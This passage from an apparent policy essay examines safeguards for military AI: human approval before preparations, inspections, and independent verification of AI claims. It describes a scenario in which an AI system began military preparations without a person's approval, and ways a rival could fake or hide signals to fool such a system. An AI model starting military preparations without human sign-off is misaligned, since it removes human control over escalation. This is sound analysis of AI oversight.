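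Before a crisis, states can agree on confidence-building measures, which make military activity less alarming, such as giving notice of missile tests. For strategic AI, the most useful measure might be a promise that no system can begin military preparations without a person's approval. In the 2018 scenario, this would have stopped the first step after the collision. It would also have served China's own interest, since its automatic preparations gained it very little and frightened its enemy.

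### Inspections and the price of openness

Price and colleagues imagine inspections of military AI, and something like the Open Skies treaty, which allowed its members to fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. Inspectors might give a rival's system a series of invented crises and record its advice. This would help each side predict the other's system. In the earlier model, it would let each side estimate the other's *k*, which is how strongly its system reacts to a higher alert.

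Nobody has publicly agreed to anything like this. The paper argues that arms control would have seemed just as unrealistic to American and Soviet leaders in the late 1940s. That is fair, but the Open Skies treaty is now a discouraging example, because the United States left it in 2020 and Russia followed in 2021.

Software is also much harder to inspect than missiles. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) lists five principles for using AI in this field, one of which is that international verification is difficult. Even a model as large as DeepSeek V4 Pro can fit on a single disk drive. A government could show inspectors one model and use another, or show them its current model and replace it the next day.

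If inspections did work, they could help an enemy deceive the system. For example, China might learn that EARS treats extra power at railgun sites as a sign of attack. It could then run the generators at random for months until the Americans stopped paying attention, or find another source of power before a real attack.

| What a state reveals | How this could calm a rival | How a rival could exploit it |
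|---|---|---|
| That its AI cannot start military preparations | The rival need not fear a sudden automatic mobilisation | Hardly at all |
| How its AI responded to invented crises | The rival can estimate how strongly it will react | It can learn how far to go without causing alarm |
| Which signals its AI treats as signs of attack | The rival can avoid sending them by accident | It can hide them or fake them |
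| The model itself | The rival can run its own tests | It can search in secret for data that fools the model |

A state would be sensible to reveal its system's limits before its methods. The enemy still wouldn't understand the system, but might not need to. A promise that the system can't move any forces is useful if the enemy believes it, even if nobody can explain the system's advice.

Broader international rules seem unlikely soon. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

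### A second source that the machine has not touched

One of the most promising safeguards is a rule that government staff must confirm any important claim from an AI with evidence that has not passed through the AI. The 2018 proposals do not include this rule. It would stop false information near the start of the chain, and it requires neither a treaty nor a way to read a neural network. Officials discovered the mistake about the Chinese ship this way, but only after forces had prepared to board the ship.

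Checking each warning against a second, independent system can make warnings much more reliable. In the earlier example, a warning system that was 99 per cent accurate gave 1,098 warnings, of which only 99, or about 9 per cent, were right. A second system that was equally accurate would confirm about 98 of the 99 true warnings but only about 10 of the 999 false ones. About 91 per cent of the warnings given by both systems would therefore be right.

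Checking warnings with a second system works only if the two systems make different mistakes. If the second were a copy of the first and read the same data, it would confirm all 1,098 warnings, and the chance that any given warning was right would still be 9 per cent. Similarly, two intelligence agencies that used the same chatbot could appear to confirm each other, so analysts need to know which reports an AI helped to write. Each claim in a report could carry a label identifying any AI involved and a link to the original evidence.

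Governments could look for such weaknesses before a crisis. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for every nuclear-armed state to review its safeguards against nuclear accidents and mistakes with AI in mind. Reviewers could trace each piece of information that reaches the president and identify where an AI has selected, summarised or interpreted it. They could also check whether supposedly independent sources depend on the same model.

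Checking takes time and people, which commanders who adopted AI to work faster may resent. It also works better for facts than for intentions, because no sensor can confirm that a rival has decided to attack. To find that out, a leader might have to ask the rival and judge whether to believe the answer.
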